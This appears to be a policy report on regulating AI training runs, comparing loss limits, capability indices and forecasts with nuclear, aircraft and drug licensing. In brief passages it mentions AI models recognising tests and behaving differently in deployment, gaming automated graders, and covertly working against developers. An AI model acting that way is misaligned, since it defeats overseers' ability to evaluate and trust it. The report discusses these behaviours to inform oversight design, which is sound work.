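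Pachocki's partial answer is that pre-training creates a model's latent abilities and post-training draws them out. GPT-4 could already reason usefully in a chain of thought, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. If he is right, a limit on loss would restrict the abilities available for post-training to draw out. But such a limit would be very hard to set. In 2023, a regulator would have had to work out what three years of unknown post-training methods could draw out of a model with GPT-4's loss, with no scaling law to help.

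It is also unclear how much of the leap in mathematics came from the lower loss. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what happened, but points out that OpenAI's models were improving in many ways at once, so a correlation with loss was almost inevitable. A controlled test would apply the same post-training to base models with different losses. OpenAI has the models to run this test, and the results would be more useful to a reviewer than a longer chart.

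### Comparing losses between developers

Loss is an average per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's tokenizer splits a file into 250,000 tokens and another's splits it into 200,000. If the first company's model has a loss of 0.80, its total error on the file is 200,000. A model from the second company with the same total error would have a loss of 1.00 and would wrongly look much worse.

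Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes the difference, so both models in this example score 0.29 bits per byte. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes another correction, which multiplies each model's log-perplexity by its token count and then converts the total to a common tokenizer. This correction works for any language model that predicts tokens.

The problem may affect OpenAI's series too. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a reported loss of 0.91 would equal 0.86 on the old scale. That difference is more than half of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so part of the flat stretch before GPT-5.3 could come from the new tokenizer.

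Microsoft has shown that two companies can compare their models directly. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The companies use the same tokenizer, so the figures needed no conversion. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, called access to OpenAI's test set a special case and said that comparisons across the industry might need bits per byte and different test sets.

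Choosing the test set is harder than choosing the tokenizer. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. Code would also be a poor test of a future model trained mainly on biology, which could have a mediocre loss on code and still encode a great deal of information about viruses. A developer could even exploit this by leaving most code out of pre-training to keep the model's loss above the limit, then adding the code in a later stage that it calls post-training.

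A broader test would make this harder. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures how well models predict text from 546 English and code domains, because the usual single figure combines very different kinds of writing. A reviewer could use such a collection to set separate limits for code, chemistry and biology. The reviewer would need to run the test itself and keep the texts secret, because an applicant with a copy could train on them.

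### How much does a lower loss mean?

A lower loss does not always mean more correct answers, as Google DeepMind researchers cautioned in PYMNTS's account of OpenAI's proposal. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) uses a mathematical analysis to find that a more confident model gets the better perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match.

In an invented example, two models repeatedly choose between two possible tokens. One is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 95%. The other is right 75% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 75%. The more accurate model has the worse loss, 0.64 compared with 0.56, because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. Two base models made in similar ways are unlikely to differ this much in confidence, so the objection matters most when a reviewer compares models made with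 different methods.

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code either. The table shows how the importance of a fall in loss depends on this floor.

| Assumed floor | Share of reducible loss removed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.99 to 0.91) | Share removed from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 44% |

The two falls are almost equal in size, but if the floor is 0.6, the later one removes twice as large a share of the remaining error. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. Regulators should therefore not space successive limits evenly. They also can't count on a precise estimate of the floor, since the two fits to the Chinchilla experiments gave different estimates of it.

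Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small test set alone should not create a steep fall, because much of the random error cancels when every model is tested on the same text. A more worrying possibility is that the newer models' training data happened to include code more like OpenAI's. OpenAI could check this by publishing the same series for a second, unrelated text.

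Some models have no exact loss to compare. The usual score for a diffusion language model is only an upper bound on its loss. If developers were not allowed to go below a loss of 0.70, a diffusion model with a true loss of 0.69 might report 0.75 and pass, because the score makes it look less capable than it is. Looped models have an exact loss, but it varies with the number of loops and understates how well they reason. A system that learned mainly by acting in simulated environments might not predict text at all. OpenAI's post of 30 November says that shared standards must accommodate different technical approaches, but it doesn't explain how to convert their results into perplexity.

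### Capability tests and combined indices

A test of finished models avoids several of these problems. It can compare a diffusion model with a transformer, and the score reflects RL, tools and inference as well as pre-training. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations but has not named a specific one as an alternative to perplexity.

Tests go out of date faster than loss does. Pachocki points out that models had largely mastered the tests of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4. Researchers would also have learned almost nothing about GPT-2 from today's tests. A law that specified a test could become useless within a few years.

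A developer's choice of training data can also raise scores. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compared the words in pre-training data with those in many standard tests. Models tended to score higher when the word frequencies in the data were closer to those in the test. The scores may therefore partly reflect familiarity with a test's vocabulary, even when the exact questions were never in the training data.

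The tester's set-up also makes a large difference to the score. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a consultancy's review of OpenAI's launch claims, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in OpenAI's table and 63% in another measurement. In cybersecurity, it scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Whether the model exceeded a legal limit of 90% would therefore depend on which figure the law used.

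Combining many tests into one index reduces the influence of any single test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI model together, so it can place models on one scale even if they took different tests. But as with IQ scores, the distance between points on that scale depends on the statistical model, so a ten-point increase from a low score may not represent the same gain in ability as a ten-point increase from a high one.

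Changes to an index's tests also make its scores hard to compare over time. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GLM-5.2* gives GPT-6 Astra 53 points on the company's general index. By late November, Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models were tied at 62 at comparable settings, while OpenAI's charts used version 5.0.1 of the index. Unless both scores come from the same version, the nine-point difference reflects changes in the tests as well as better models. A regulator would have to either freeze one version in law and accept that it will eventually stop distinguishing between the best models, or rescale the limit with every update.

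Most indices also average the wrong abilities for a safety review. Artificial Analysis publishes separate indices for law, health, engineering and economics. All four include a test of professional work, but none is designed to measure how much a model helps with weapons. A model could reach a dangerous level in one field while its average barely changed. The reviewer would do better to set a separate limit for each dangerous ability and use an index only to select models for closer examination.

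A model can also score well on capability tests and still behave poorly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Mowshowitz found the new Astra brilliant at hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. He also thought it was good at pleasing an automated grader in ways that might not match the user's intent. A reviewer who looked only at loss or an index of professional tasks would have missed these problems.

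### What outsiders can see

On 23 November, Hindustan Times reported that figures from other laboratories were unavailable. Anthropic may have a legal reason for caution. It recently sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz notes that the quiet period lasts until 14 December. A company that publishes an important figure soon after a share sale risks questions about why the prospectus left it out.

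Anthropic had already let one outside group, METR, interview its researchers and examine confidential benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal estimates of progress. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of the conclusions matched his own.

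Anthropic redacted much of the published report. McCandlish admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would show competitors how to achieve it. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection to using loss in an approval system than to publishing it, because a reviewer with legal powers could see the same kind of data without making it public.

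### The result does not exist before the run

An applicant can declare a training run's FLOP in advance, but can only forecast its loss and test scores. The forecast would come from a scaling law, with compute as one of its inputs, so under a limit on loss the reviewer would still have to make a prediction, though of a different quantity.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately from small runs with the same method. The later series shows that an outsider without such runs could be badly wrong, since anyone who extended the nearly flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would have expected little change in 2026, just before the loss fell steeply. If the limit were 0.70, a forecast error of 0.03 would not matter for a run expected to reach 0.80, but it could reverse the decision on one expected to reach 0.72. Even with a perfect forecast of 0.69, the reviewer would not know what a model at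 that level can do, and Pachocki admits that he does not know either.

A limit on loss is easier to use once the run has begun. Testing a model on 10 million held-out tokens takes about one three-millionth of the compute needed to pre-train it on 10 trillion. A reviewer could check the loss every day and require a pause if it fell to 0.70, regardless of the forecast in the application or the method's efficiency.

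The applicant's learning-rate schedule complicates this check, because the loss usually falls faster for a while when the developer lowers the learning rate towards the end of training. A model that has a loss of 0.72 in the middle of a run might reach 0.69 if the developer started lowering the rate at that point. The reviewer would have to set the loss that triggers a pause above the limit, or ask the applicant to finish training a copy of the model early and test that copy.

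Capability tests come even later. The applicant can test the base model during pre-training, but the reviewer will learn little from the scores about abilities that RL and long reasoning bring out afterwards. By the time the reviewer can measure those abilities, the applicant has paid for most of the run, and the parameters are already on its servers, where someone could steal them.

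## How do other licensing bodies treat a design with no operating record?

Regulators of nuclear reactors, aircraft and medicines regularly judge products that nobody has used before. Their applicants can usually offer more evidence than a developer asking to start a training run, because they can test a battery on the ground or give a drug to animals first. Even so, a battery for the Boeing 787 and an antibody called TGN1412 passed their tests and then failed badly. The antibody failed on the first day people received it.

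### Reactors: evidence for each safety feature, or a full-size prototype

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has mostly dealt with light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Its rule 10 CFR 50.43(e) covers designs that differ significantly from the light-water reactors the NRC licensed before 1997, or that use innovative means to stay safe. The rule, in eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*, gives applicants two routes to approval.

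On the first route, the applicant must show that each safety feature works, through analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination of these. It must also show that the features affect each other only in acceptable ways. It needs enough data to check the analytical tools behind its safety case, covering normal operation, transients (such as a sudden change in power) and specified accidents.

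The second route is to test a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. A scale model would not qualify, because the eCFR requires a prototype to be similar to the planned design "in all features and size". The prototype might fail during the tests, so the NRC can restrict its site and operation or demand extra safety features.

In an application for a training run, the analytical tool is the scaling law. A reviewer who followed the reactor rule would require data on how well scaling laws predict the abilities that matter for safety, under relevant conditions such as long reasoning. A well-fitted curve alone would not be enough. OpenAI's pilot runs for GPT-4 would have come close to that standard for predicting loss, but not for predicting performance on the hardest programming problems.

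Developers can now choose a newer framework, Part 53, instead. The NRC affirmed it on 25 March 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), and it took effect on 29 April. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes it as optional and suited to a wider range of technologies. The NRC expects it to let developers complete licensing in stages. The standard of evidence is similar. eCFR's *Design requirements* lists analysis, test programmes, prototype testing and operating experience as ways to show that each required feature meets its criteria. The older rule was still in force in June 2026. Goldberg's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* (2026) reports that the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor licensing rules in September.

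A rule that the NRC finalised in autumn 2026 lets applicants support a commercial licence with test data from military and Energy Department demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* explains that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Radiant Industries might build up a record this way for Kaleidos, a self-contained reactor that would produce 1 megawatt of electricity. The US Army wants small reactors on its bases, and in October it assessed a location for three Kaleidos units at Fort Benning, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). If Radiant later used results from Fort Benning to support a commercial plant, it would have to show that they also applied to that plant.

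Radiant is also seeking permission for its Tennessee fuel facility one phase at a time. Its current application covers receiving and storing fresh fuel and preparing it for the reactors. Later phases, which may include fuelling and testing the reactors, would need separate licences. The current application is for a licence to handle nuclear material, which would not settle whether Kaleidos meets 50.43(e). The NRC had not granted the licence by 23 November.

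Some critics object to using military data to license commercial reactors because the military accepts different levels of risk and some of the data may be classified, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently. Independent review takes expertise, and one of the NRC's commissioners told Congress that the agency had lost very senior, experienced staff. From February 2027, the NRC plans to focus its advisory committee of outside experts on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). A body that reviews AI training runs and has few experts could similarly reserve them for unfamiliar training methods.

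### Aircraft: new conditions for the 787's batteries

When existing aviation rules contain no adequate standard for a novel feature, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions for that design. These conditions are meant to make the design as safe as the existing rules would make a conventional one. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), for example, sets them for a Safran electric engine.

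In 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries as the 787's main battery and for its auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. The existing battery rules dated from 1965 and were expanded in the 1970s after nickel-cadmium batteries caught fire. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) explains that lithium-ion batteries are much more prone to thermal runaway, in which heat inside a cell sets off reactions that produce more heat. Some types also contain a flammable liquid.

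The FAA set nine conditions, which took effect in November 2007. Boeing had to:

- keep cells at safe temperatures and pressures during charging and discharging, even after foreseeable equipment failures
- rule out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure
- prevent a hazardous build-up of explosive or toxic gas
- meet the fire-protection rules for flammable fluids
- keep escaping corrosive fluids and gases from seriously damaging nearby equipment
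- prevent the heat of a short circuit from endangering the aircraft
- control charging automatically, with a warning and a cut-off
- warn the crew if an essential battery had too little charge for departure
- provide instructions for maintenance and storage.

The Air Line Pilots Association asked the FAA to require a way for the crew to put out battery fires. The FAA left the conditions unchanged, replying that they were intended to prevent such fires.

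The second condition describes almost exactly what went wrong in 2013, so the FAA had foreseen the danger. But the evidence that Boeing had met the condition was weak.

In Boeing's safety assessment, the probability of a catastrophic event, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, had to be below one in a billion per flight hour. For a hazardous event, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit was one in ten million. Boeing classed a battery fire as catastrophic, and the release of gas or smoke without fire as hazardous. It concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and that a short circuit inside a cell would make that cell vent gas but leave the others safe.

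Two pieces of evidence supported this conclusion. The battery's Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had about 14,000 industrial lithium-ion cells of similar design in service, and none had failed. From this record, Boeing estimated that venting would occur about once in 10 million flight hours. In November 2006, GS Yuasa had also driven a steel nail into one cell of a charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent.

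### Two failures in 52,000 hours

The 787 received its certificate in August 2011. On 7 January 2013, the auxiliary battery of a parked Japan Airlines 787 caught fire in Boston. No passengers were aboard, and one firefighter suffered minor injuries. On 16 January, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing.

By then, the world's 787s had flown less than 52,000 hours. Two failures in that time amount to one every 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the rate Boeing had assumed. If its estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures in so few hours would have been about 1 in 74,000.

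The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, examined both pieces of evidence. Its *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) accepts that GS Yuasa's statistical method was normal for components used under similar stress. If the 14,000 industrial cells had run continuously for two years without a failure, they would have accumulated about 245 million cell-hours. A standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible failure rate, with 95% confidence, at three divided by that total. For an eight-cell battery, that limit is about one failure in 10 million hours.

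The calculation works only if cells on an aircraft fail as rarely as cells in industrial equipment. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the two workloads and environments. Changes in altitude, for example, could cause new kinds of failure in aircraft cells or make known ones more frequent.

The nail test had a similar problem. GS Yuasa ran it once, on a preproduction battery, at the temperature of a typical flight. The battery case is electrically grounded in the aircraft, but GS Yuasa left it ungrounded in the test. After the 2013 failures, US and Japanese investigators repeated the test under other conditions.

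| Test | Temperature | Case grounded, as on the aircraft | Did thermal runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | 10–15°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | Yes | Yes, to several cells |
| Japanese investigators | 70°C | Yes | Yes, to several cells |
| NTSB and Underwriters Laboratories | 70°C | No | Yes, to all cells |

Either grounding the case or heating the battery to its maximum operating temperature changed the result. Boeing had taken that maximum, 70°C, from the nickel-cadmium batteries on its other aircraft. Tests after the fire showed that the new cells began to heat themselves at 62°C.

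Boeing's safety assessment did not explicitly state its assumption that a short circuit would affect only one cell. Draft FAA guidance, which Boeing said it had used, called for extra caution in the analysis or the design when an important assumption could not be fully justified. FAA engineers and the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA both missed the problem. Nobody had linked the condition on uncontrolled heating to a test of whether the battery met it. The FAA also knew of two earlier warnings, a development battery that caught fire in 2006 and another that vented in 2009. GS Yuasa and its contractor redesigned the battery each time, mainly to protect it against faulty charging.

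The FAA grounded US 787s on 16 January and approved a modified battery in April, with more insulation between the cells and a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. Boeing had tried to make failures rarer, and the new design would also protect the aircraft if the estimated failure rate was wrong again. A joint review by the FAA and Boeing later concluded that the 787 was soundly designed and met its intended safety level. The NTSB made a narrower criticism, faulting Boeing for not designing for the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA for not noticing. It recommended that the FAA consult independent experts as early as possible when certifying new technology.

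### Medicines: a dose 500 times below the safe level in monkeys

TGN1412 is an antibody designed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by activating T cells, a type of immune cell, through a receptor called CD28. Before the first human trial, the developers looked for a dose that did not harm animals. According to *TGN1412*, a history of the drug, they considered monkeys suitable because the antibody also binds to their CD28. Monkeys given 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks showed no harm.

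On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received the drug. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of dose prediction, reports that their dose was 500 times lower than the no-harm level, which works out at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* says the researchers dosed all six men simultaneously, but it gives the dose as the no-harm level itself, which conflicts with the 500-fold margin. All six developed a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release a flood of signalling molecules, and needed intensive care because their lungs were so badly affected. Nobody died, but *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, reports that some of the men were permanently injured.

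The margin of 500 didn't protect the volunteers because their reaction was different in kind from the monkeys', not just stronger. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes this to a difference between humans and monkeys in how CD28 is distributed on certain T cells. *Living in LALA land* adds that the reaction also depended on the antibody's Fc region, whose role researchers seem to have underestimated.

Animal tests had failed in a similar way before a 1993 trial of fialuridine, an antiviral drug, in which five people died and two needed liver transplants. Tests in several species had shown no sign of the danger because a transporter found only in humans carries the drug into mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy.

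After the London trial, the European Medicines Agency issued guidance in 2007 on first trials in people. For high-risk biological drugs, it recommends starting from the minimum anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL, the lowest dose expected to have any effect in a person. It also recommends testing the drug on human tissue in the laboratory, so that researchers depend less on animal tests. The guidance also calls for sentinel dosing, in which one or a few volunteers receive the drug before the rest. If the London team had treated one man and waited, it could have spared the other five. Waiting helps only if harm appears before the next volunteers are dosed and the team has decided in advance which reactions will stop the trial.

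In 2016, a volunteer in Rennes, France, died in the first human trial of another drug, BIA 10-2474, although researchers had already run several trials of other drugs that block the same enzyme. The agency revised its guidance in response. According to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*, the revision took effect in February 2018 and also covers trials that combine several early stages and adapt as results come in.

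### What a reviewer of training runs could borrow

The burden of proof is the easiest part of nuclear licensing to apply to AI. Under 10 CFR 50.43(e), the NRC can turn down an application for an unfamiliar reactor because it has too little evidence, without having to show that the reactor is dangerous. A reviewer of AI training runs could treat a new architecture with no scaling record the same way.

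The 787 shows that putting the burden of proof on applicants achieves little if reviewers accept weak evidence. Regulators could require applicants to link each safety requirement to the assumptions behind it and the tests that support them, as the NTSB recommended for new aircraft technology. For example, if a model must not help anyone make a biological weapon but the developer has forecast only its mathematics scores, writing down the link would reveal before the run began that evidence for the weapons requirement was missing.

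In every failure, the proxy resembled what it stood in for in most respects. The industrial cells had a similar design, the antibody bound to monkeys' CD28, and drugs closely related to the French one had already been tested in people. AI forecasts use comparable proxies, such as smaller models, easier tasks or another developer's results.

A wider safety margin helps little when the proxy may differ in kind from the real case. Cutting a FLOP limit tenfold for unfamiliar methods would protect against a method five times as efficient as expected, but not reliably against RL that teaches a skill the pilot runs never showed. Evidence closer to the real case, such as large pilots in the intended RL environments, would help more, just as tests on human tissue do.

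The NRC asks for a full-size prototype because a smaller plant may not behave like the real one. A full-size prototype of a training run would be the run itself, but a reviewer could still copy the NRC's extra restrictions on prototypes. For instance, the reviewer could require a secure facility and forbid outside access until the tests are complete.

Starting small carries over less well from drug trials to AI training. A volunteer's reaction to a tiny dose is direct evidence about people, but a small model may lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous. Checking a full-size run at intervals, as staged approval would require, is closer to sentinel dosing.

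When an applicant cannot justify an important assumption, the reviewer can ask what will happen if it is wrong and require safeguards, such as the 787's steel battery enclosure, for that case.

### Where the comparisons break down

Reactor and aircraft regulators have numerical safety targets. The NRC's Part 53 limits the dose near a plant to 25 rem over two hours for accidents the plant must be designed to withstand, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The NRC's safety goals also limit the risk of death from accidents or cancer. No government has an equivalent target for AI models, so a reviewer cannot say how much evidence is enough. A target is not sufficient, however, since Boeing's battery met its targets only on paper.

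Reactors and AI models can also become dangerous at different stages. Construction permits are not subject to 50.43(e), so a developer can start building a reactor before it has all the evidence. This is tolerable because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down. A trained model may be dangerous as soon as someone can run it, so an AI reviewer has to decide earlier, with less evidence.

Software is also much easier to copy than an aircraft. The only US airline with 787s had six of them, and the FAA could ground all six until mechanics had replaced the batteries. Once people outside the company have copied a model's parameters, no regulator can recall them. Use can grow much faster too. The 787 fleet took about 16 months after its first delivery to reach almost 52,000 flight hours. A chatbot with a million users who each spend three minutes a day with it reaches 50,000 hours of use in one day.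 A common fault would show up quickly, but by then it might have affected many people.

Identical copies of a model have no manufacturing defects of their own, such as the wrinkles and stray debris that the NTSB found could get into GS Yuasa's battery cells. A reviewer can therefore test exactly the model the developer will release, and repeat a test thousands of times. This advantage shrinks once users fine-tune the model or connect it to new tools.

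The pace of AI development is another difficulty. The FAA took three years from Boeing's announcement to issue the final battery conditions. If a reviewer of AI training runs took that long to write conditions for each new training method, many applicants would have moved on to another by the time it finished.

Finally, a battery cannot recognise a test. A model might, and could then behave well in a full-scale trial but differently in use.

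## How should a reviewer decide on a method with no scaling record?

A nuclear regulator can reject an unfamiliar reactor for lack of evidence. A reviewer who rejected a training run for the same reason would still have to tell the applicant what evidence would be enough and what the applicant may do while collecting it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would keep a list of approved techniques, but it doesn't set out how to add new ones.

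Researchers have done more work on the form the evidence should take. A safety case is a developer's argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with each reason supported by test results or other evidence. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly otherwise. The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker. Buhl and colleagues mainly discuss the release of finished models, but they say a safety case could also inform the decision to start a training run. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners in other industries mostly think they do.

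Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most work on AI safety cases starts only after the model exists. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of choices they made throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to weigh the hazards of a new architecture before building it, for example one that performs better but makes the chain of thought harder to read. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A set of forecasts can easily become such an exercise if the applicant chooses which results to include.

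### Evidence the applicant can supply

A reviewer could use five kinds of evidence to test a forecast for a new method. The list is this report's own, based on the ways forecasts have failed in published experiments.

The applicant should hand over every pilot run of the method, including those that crashed or that it stopped early. Selective reporting in science usually makes a treatment look better than it is, but an applicant may want its method to look worse, because a weaker-looking method is less likely to need safeguards. Suppose a method scores 20% on average at 1,000 GPU-hours and 35% at 10,000, and keeps gaining 15 points with every tenfold increase in compute. It will reach 65% at a million GPU-hours. Now suppose the applicant makes five runs at 10,000 GPU-hours, which vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, and reports only the lowest score, accurately. On average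 that score will be about 33.8%, which lowers the forecast for a million GPU-hours to 61.5% and raises the forecast compute needed to reach 60% from about 460,000 to about 780,000 GPU-hours.

To check that the applicant's list of pilots is complete, the reviewer needs records the applicant cannot edit. OpenAI has a system that could produce them. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central service called Control Room, which gives every research job a unique ID and checks it whenever the job needs output from a model. RL runs need such output constantly, because the model has to write its attempts. A reviewer with a secure copy of the ID register could count the RL pilots and ask about any the applicant had left out.

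The applicant should also submit a forecast to the reviewer before each new pilot, so that it can't choose a formula after seeing the result. OpenAI similarly registered its forecasts of GPT-4's programming scores before training ended. The reviewer should accept only one forecast per run, with a range, because an applicant could otherwise submit several and cite the one that came true. A short record is still weak evidence, since an applicant whose ranges contain the result only half the time will get three forecasts in a row right in one case out of eight. A record is also evidence only for extrapolations no longer than those it includes. Khatri and colleagues checked variants of their RL recipe by fitting a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and extending it to 16,000, and the forecasts for their two largest runs extended only 2-fold and 2.8-fold.

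Fitting at least two curve shapes to the same data shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of curve. The applicant can undermine this check by leaving out inconvenient early results. There is sometimes a good reason to exclude early results, and Khatri and colleagues usually did so because it made the fits more stable. The reviewer should therefore get the raw score from every test during every pilot and fit the curves independently.

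An independent team should then repeat some of the pilots from the applicant's written description. If it gets different results, the cause may be a coding error, an unusually lucky run, or an ingredient the applicant didn't mention, such as training data from a stronger model. Repeating one pilot each at 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours takes 14,000 GPU-hours, which is 1.4% of a million-hour run and costs about $28,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. Repeating the pilots loses most of its value if the applicant picks the team, chooses which pilots to repeat, or can block an unwelcome result.

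The main objection to independent repetition is that the team repeating the work needs the full recipe, which may be a trade secret. One possible compromise is OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, which will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A reviewer with legal powers could read everything in confidence and publish much less.

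Finally, the applicant should train the standard method at the same sizes on the same data. Several sizes are needed because, as with a new architecture, the gap between the methods may change with compute. Here too, an applicant may want the new method to look ordinary and could tune it much less than the standard one, so the reviewer should require the same number of tuning runs for each.

Even complete and honest evidence of all five kinds would not reveal an ability that appears only in models larger than the pilots, so the reviewer's decision has to allow for that possibility.

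### Refusing, or assuming the worst

The reviewer could refuse the run until the method has a scaling record, treat the run as above the regulatory threshold whatever its size, approve only one limited step, approve the run with stopping points tied to measurements, or approve it under stricter containment. Few published proposals apply these options to new training methods, so arguments without a named source are this report's own analysis.

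Refusal is the only option that keeps a dangerous model from existing, and it leaves the applicant, who is best able to reduce the uncertainty, responsible for doing so. But it is hard to say what counts as a scaling record, since nobody can have results at a million GPU-hours before somebody has done a run that large. The reviewer could instead ask for results within a factor of three of the requested size, which is roughly as far as researchers have tested RL forecasts for language models. An applicant with pilots of 10,000 GPU-hours would then need runs of about 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 before it could ask for a million. Somebody has to approve those runs, so a reviewer who refuses until there is a realistic record would in practice be approving the method in steps.

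Refusal would also favour established developers. They own most of the results for the standard method and can pay for a long series of pilots, while a newcomer may have little more than a new idea. Governments could reduce this advantage by paying for pilots on a monitored public cluster.

How much a delay hurts a developer depends on whether its competitors face the same rule. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training over safety concerns. Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI later pointed out that it had accepted the competitive disadvantage of pausing without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.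 A shared reviewer would remove much of this disadvantage, except against developers in countries outside the agreement. Preparing early also helps, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk-management work before the final training run to limit the burden.

The reviewer could treat a new method as above the threshold by default. The run could then start, but the developer would have to secure the model, test it and report serious incidents, as European law already requires above 10^25 FLOP. This rule would cover a method that gets unusual capability from little compute, and would cause little delay. It would change nothing for an application already above the threshold. Unless the law set a minimum size, it would give a university team with a new method and 16 chips the same duties as a frontier laboratory.

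Applicants would also have a reason to deny that their method was new. For RL, a regulator could partly rely on Khatri and colleagues' experiments to decide which changes make a method new. In those experiments, the way of averaging the loss and the order of the training problems mostly changed how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, but the type of loss and the batch size could change the ceiling itself. The regulator could list the changes that have moved ceilings in the past. It could also count a method as new whenever the old method's scaling law fails to predict the results of its pilot runs. The list would still be necessary, because some methods match the old one in small runs and overtake it later.

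A fixed percentage is easier to apply but can miss important changes. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues require a new case once additional training has used more than 10% of the pre-training compute. Two estimates of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL are 3.75% and 20% of pre-training compute. The rule would require a new safety case under the second estimate but not the first, even though the training turned a base model into a reasoning model.

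### Small steps and measured stops

A reviewer can approve one limited step at a time, so that each step provides evidence from closer to the full run. Four steps, each a little over threefold, cover a hundredfold increase. But the reviews could take far longer than the training. A million GPU-hours takes just over four days on 10,000 chips, while four reviews of a month each would take four months. Reviewers would need deadlines and enough staff to meet them.

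A more serious danger is that a single step may be too large. Khatri and colleagues' run with larger batches went from 15% of its total gain at 4,000 GPU-hours to 66% at 16,000. A model could acquire a dangerous ability within such a step, and the reviewer would find out only when the step ended. Reviewers who approve training in steps may also be tempted to judge each stage on its own. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to write a separate safety case for pre-training, because the stages of development affect each other. Each application should therefore include the model's whole history.

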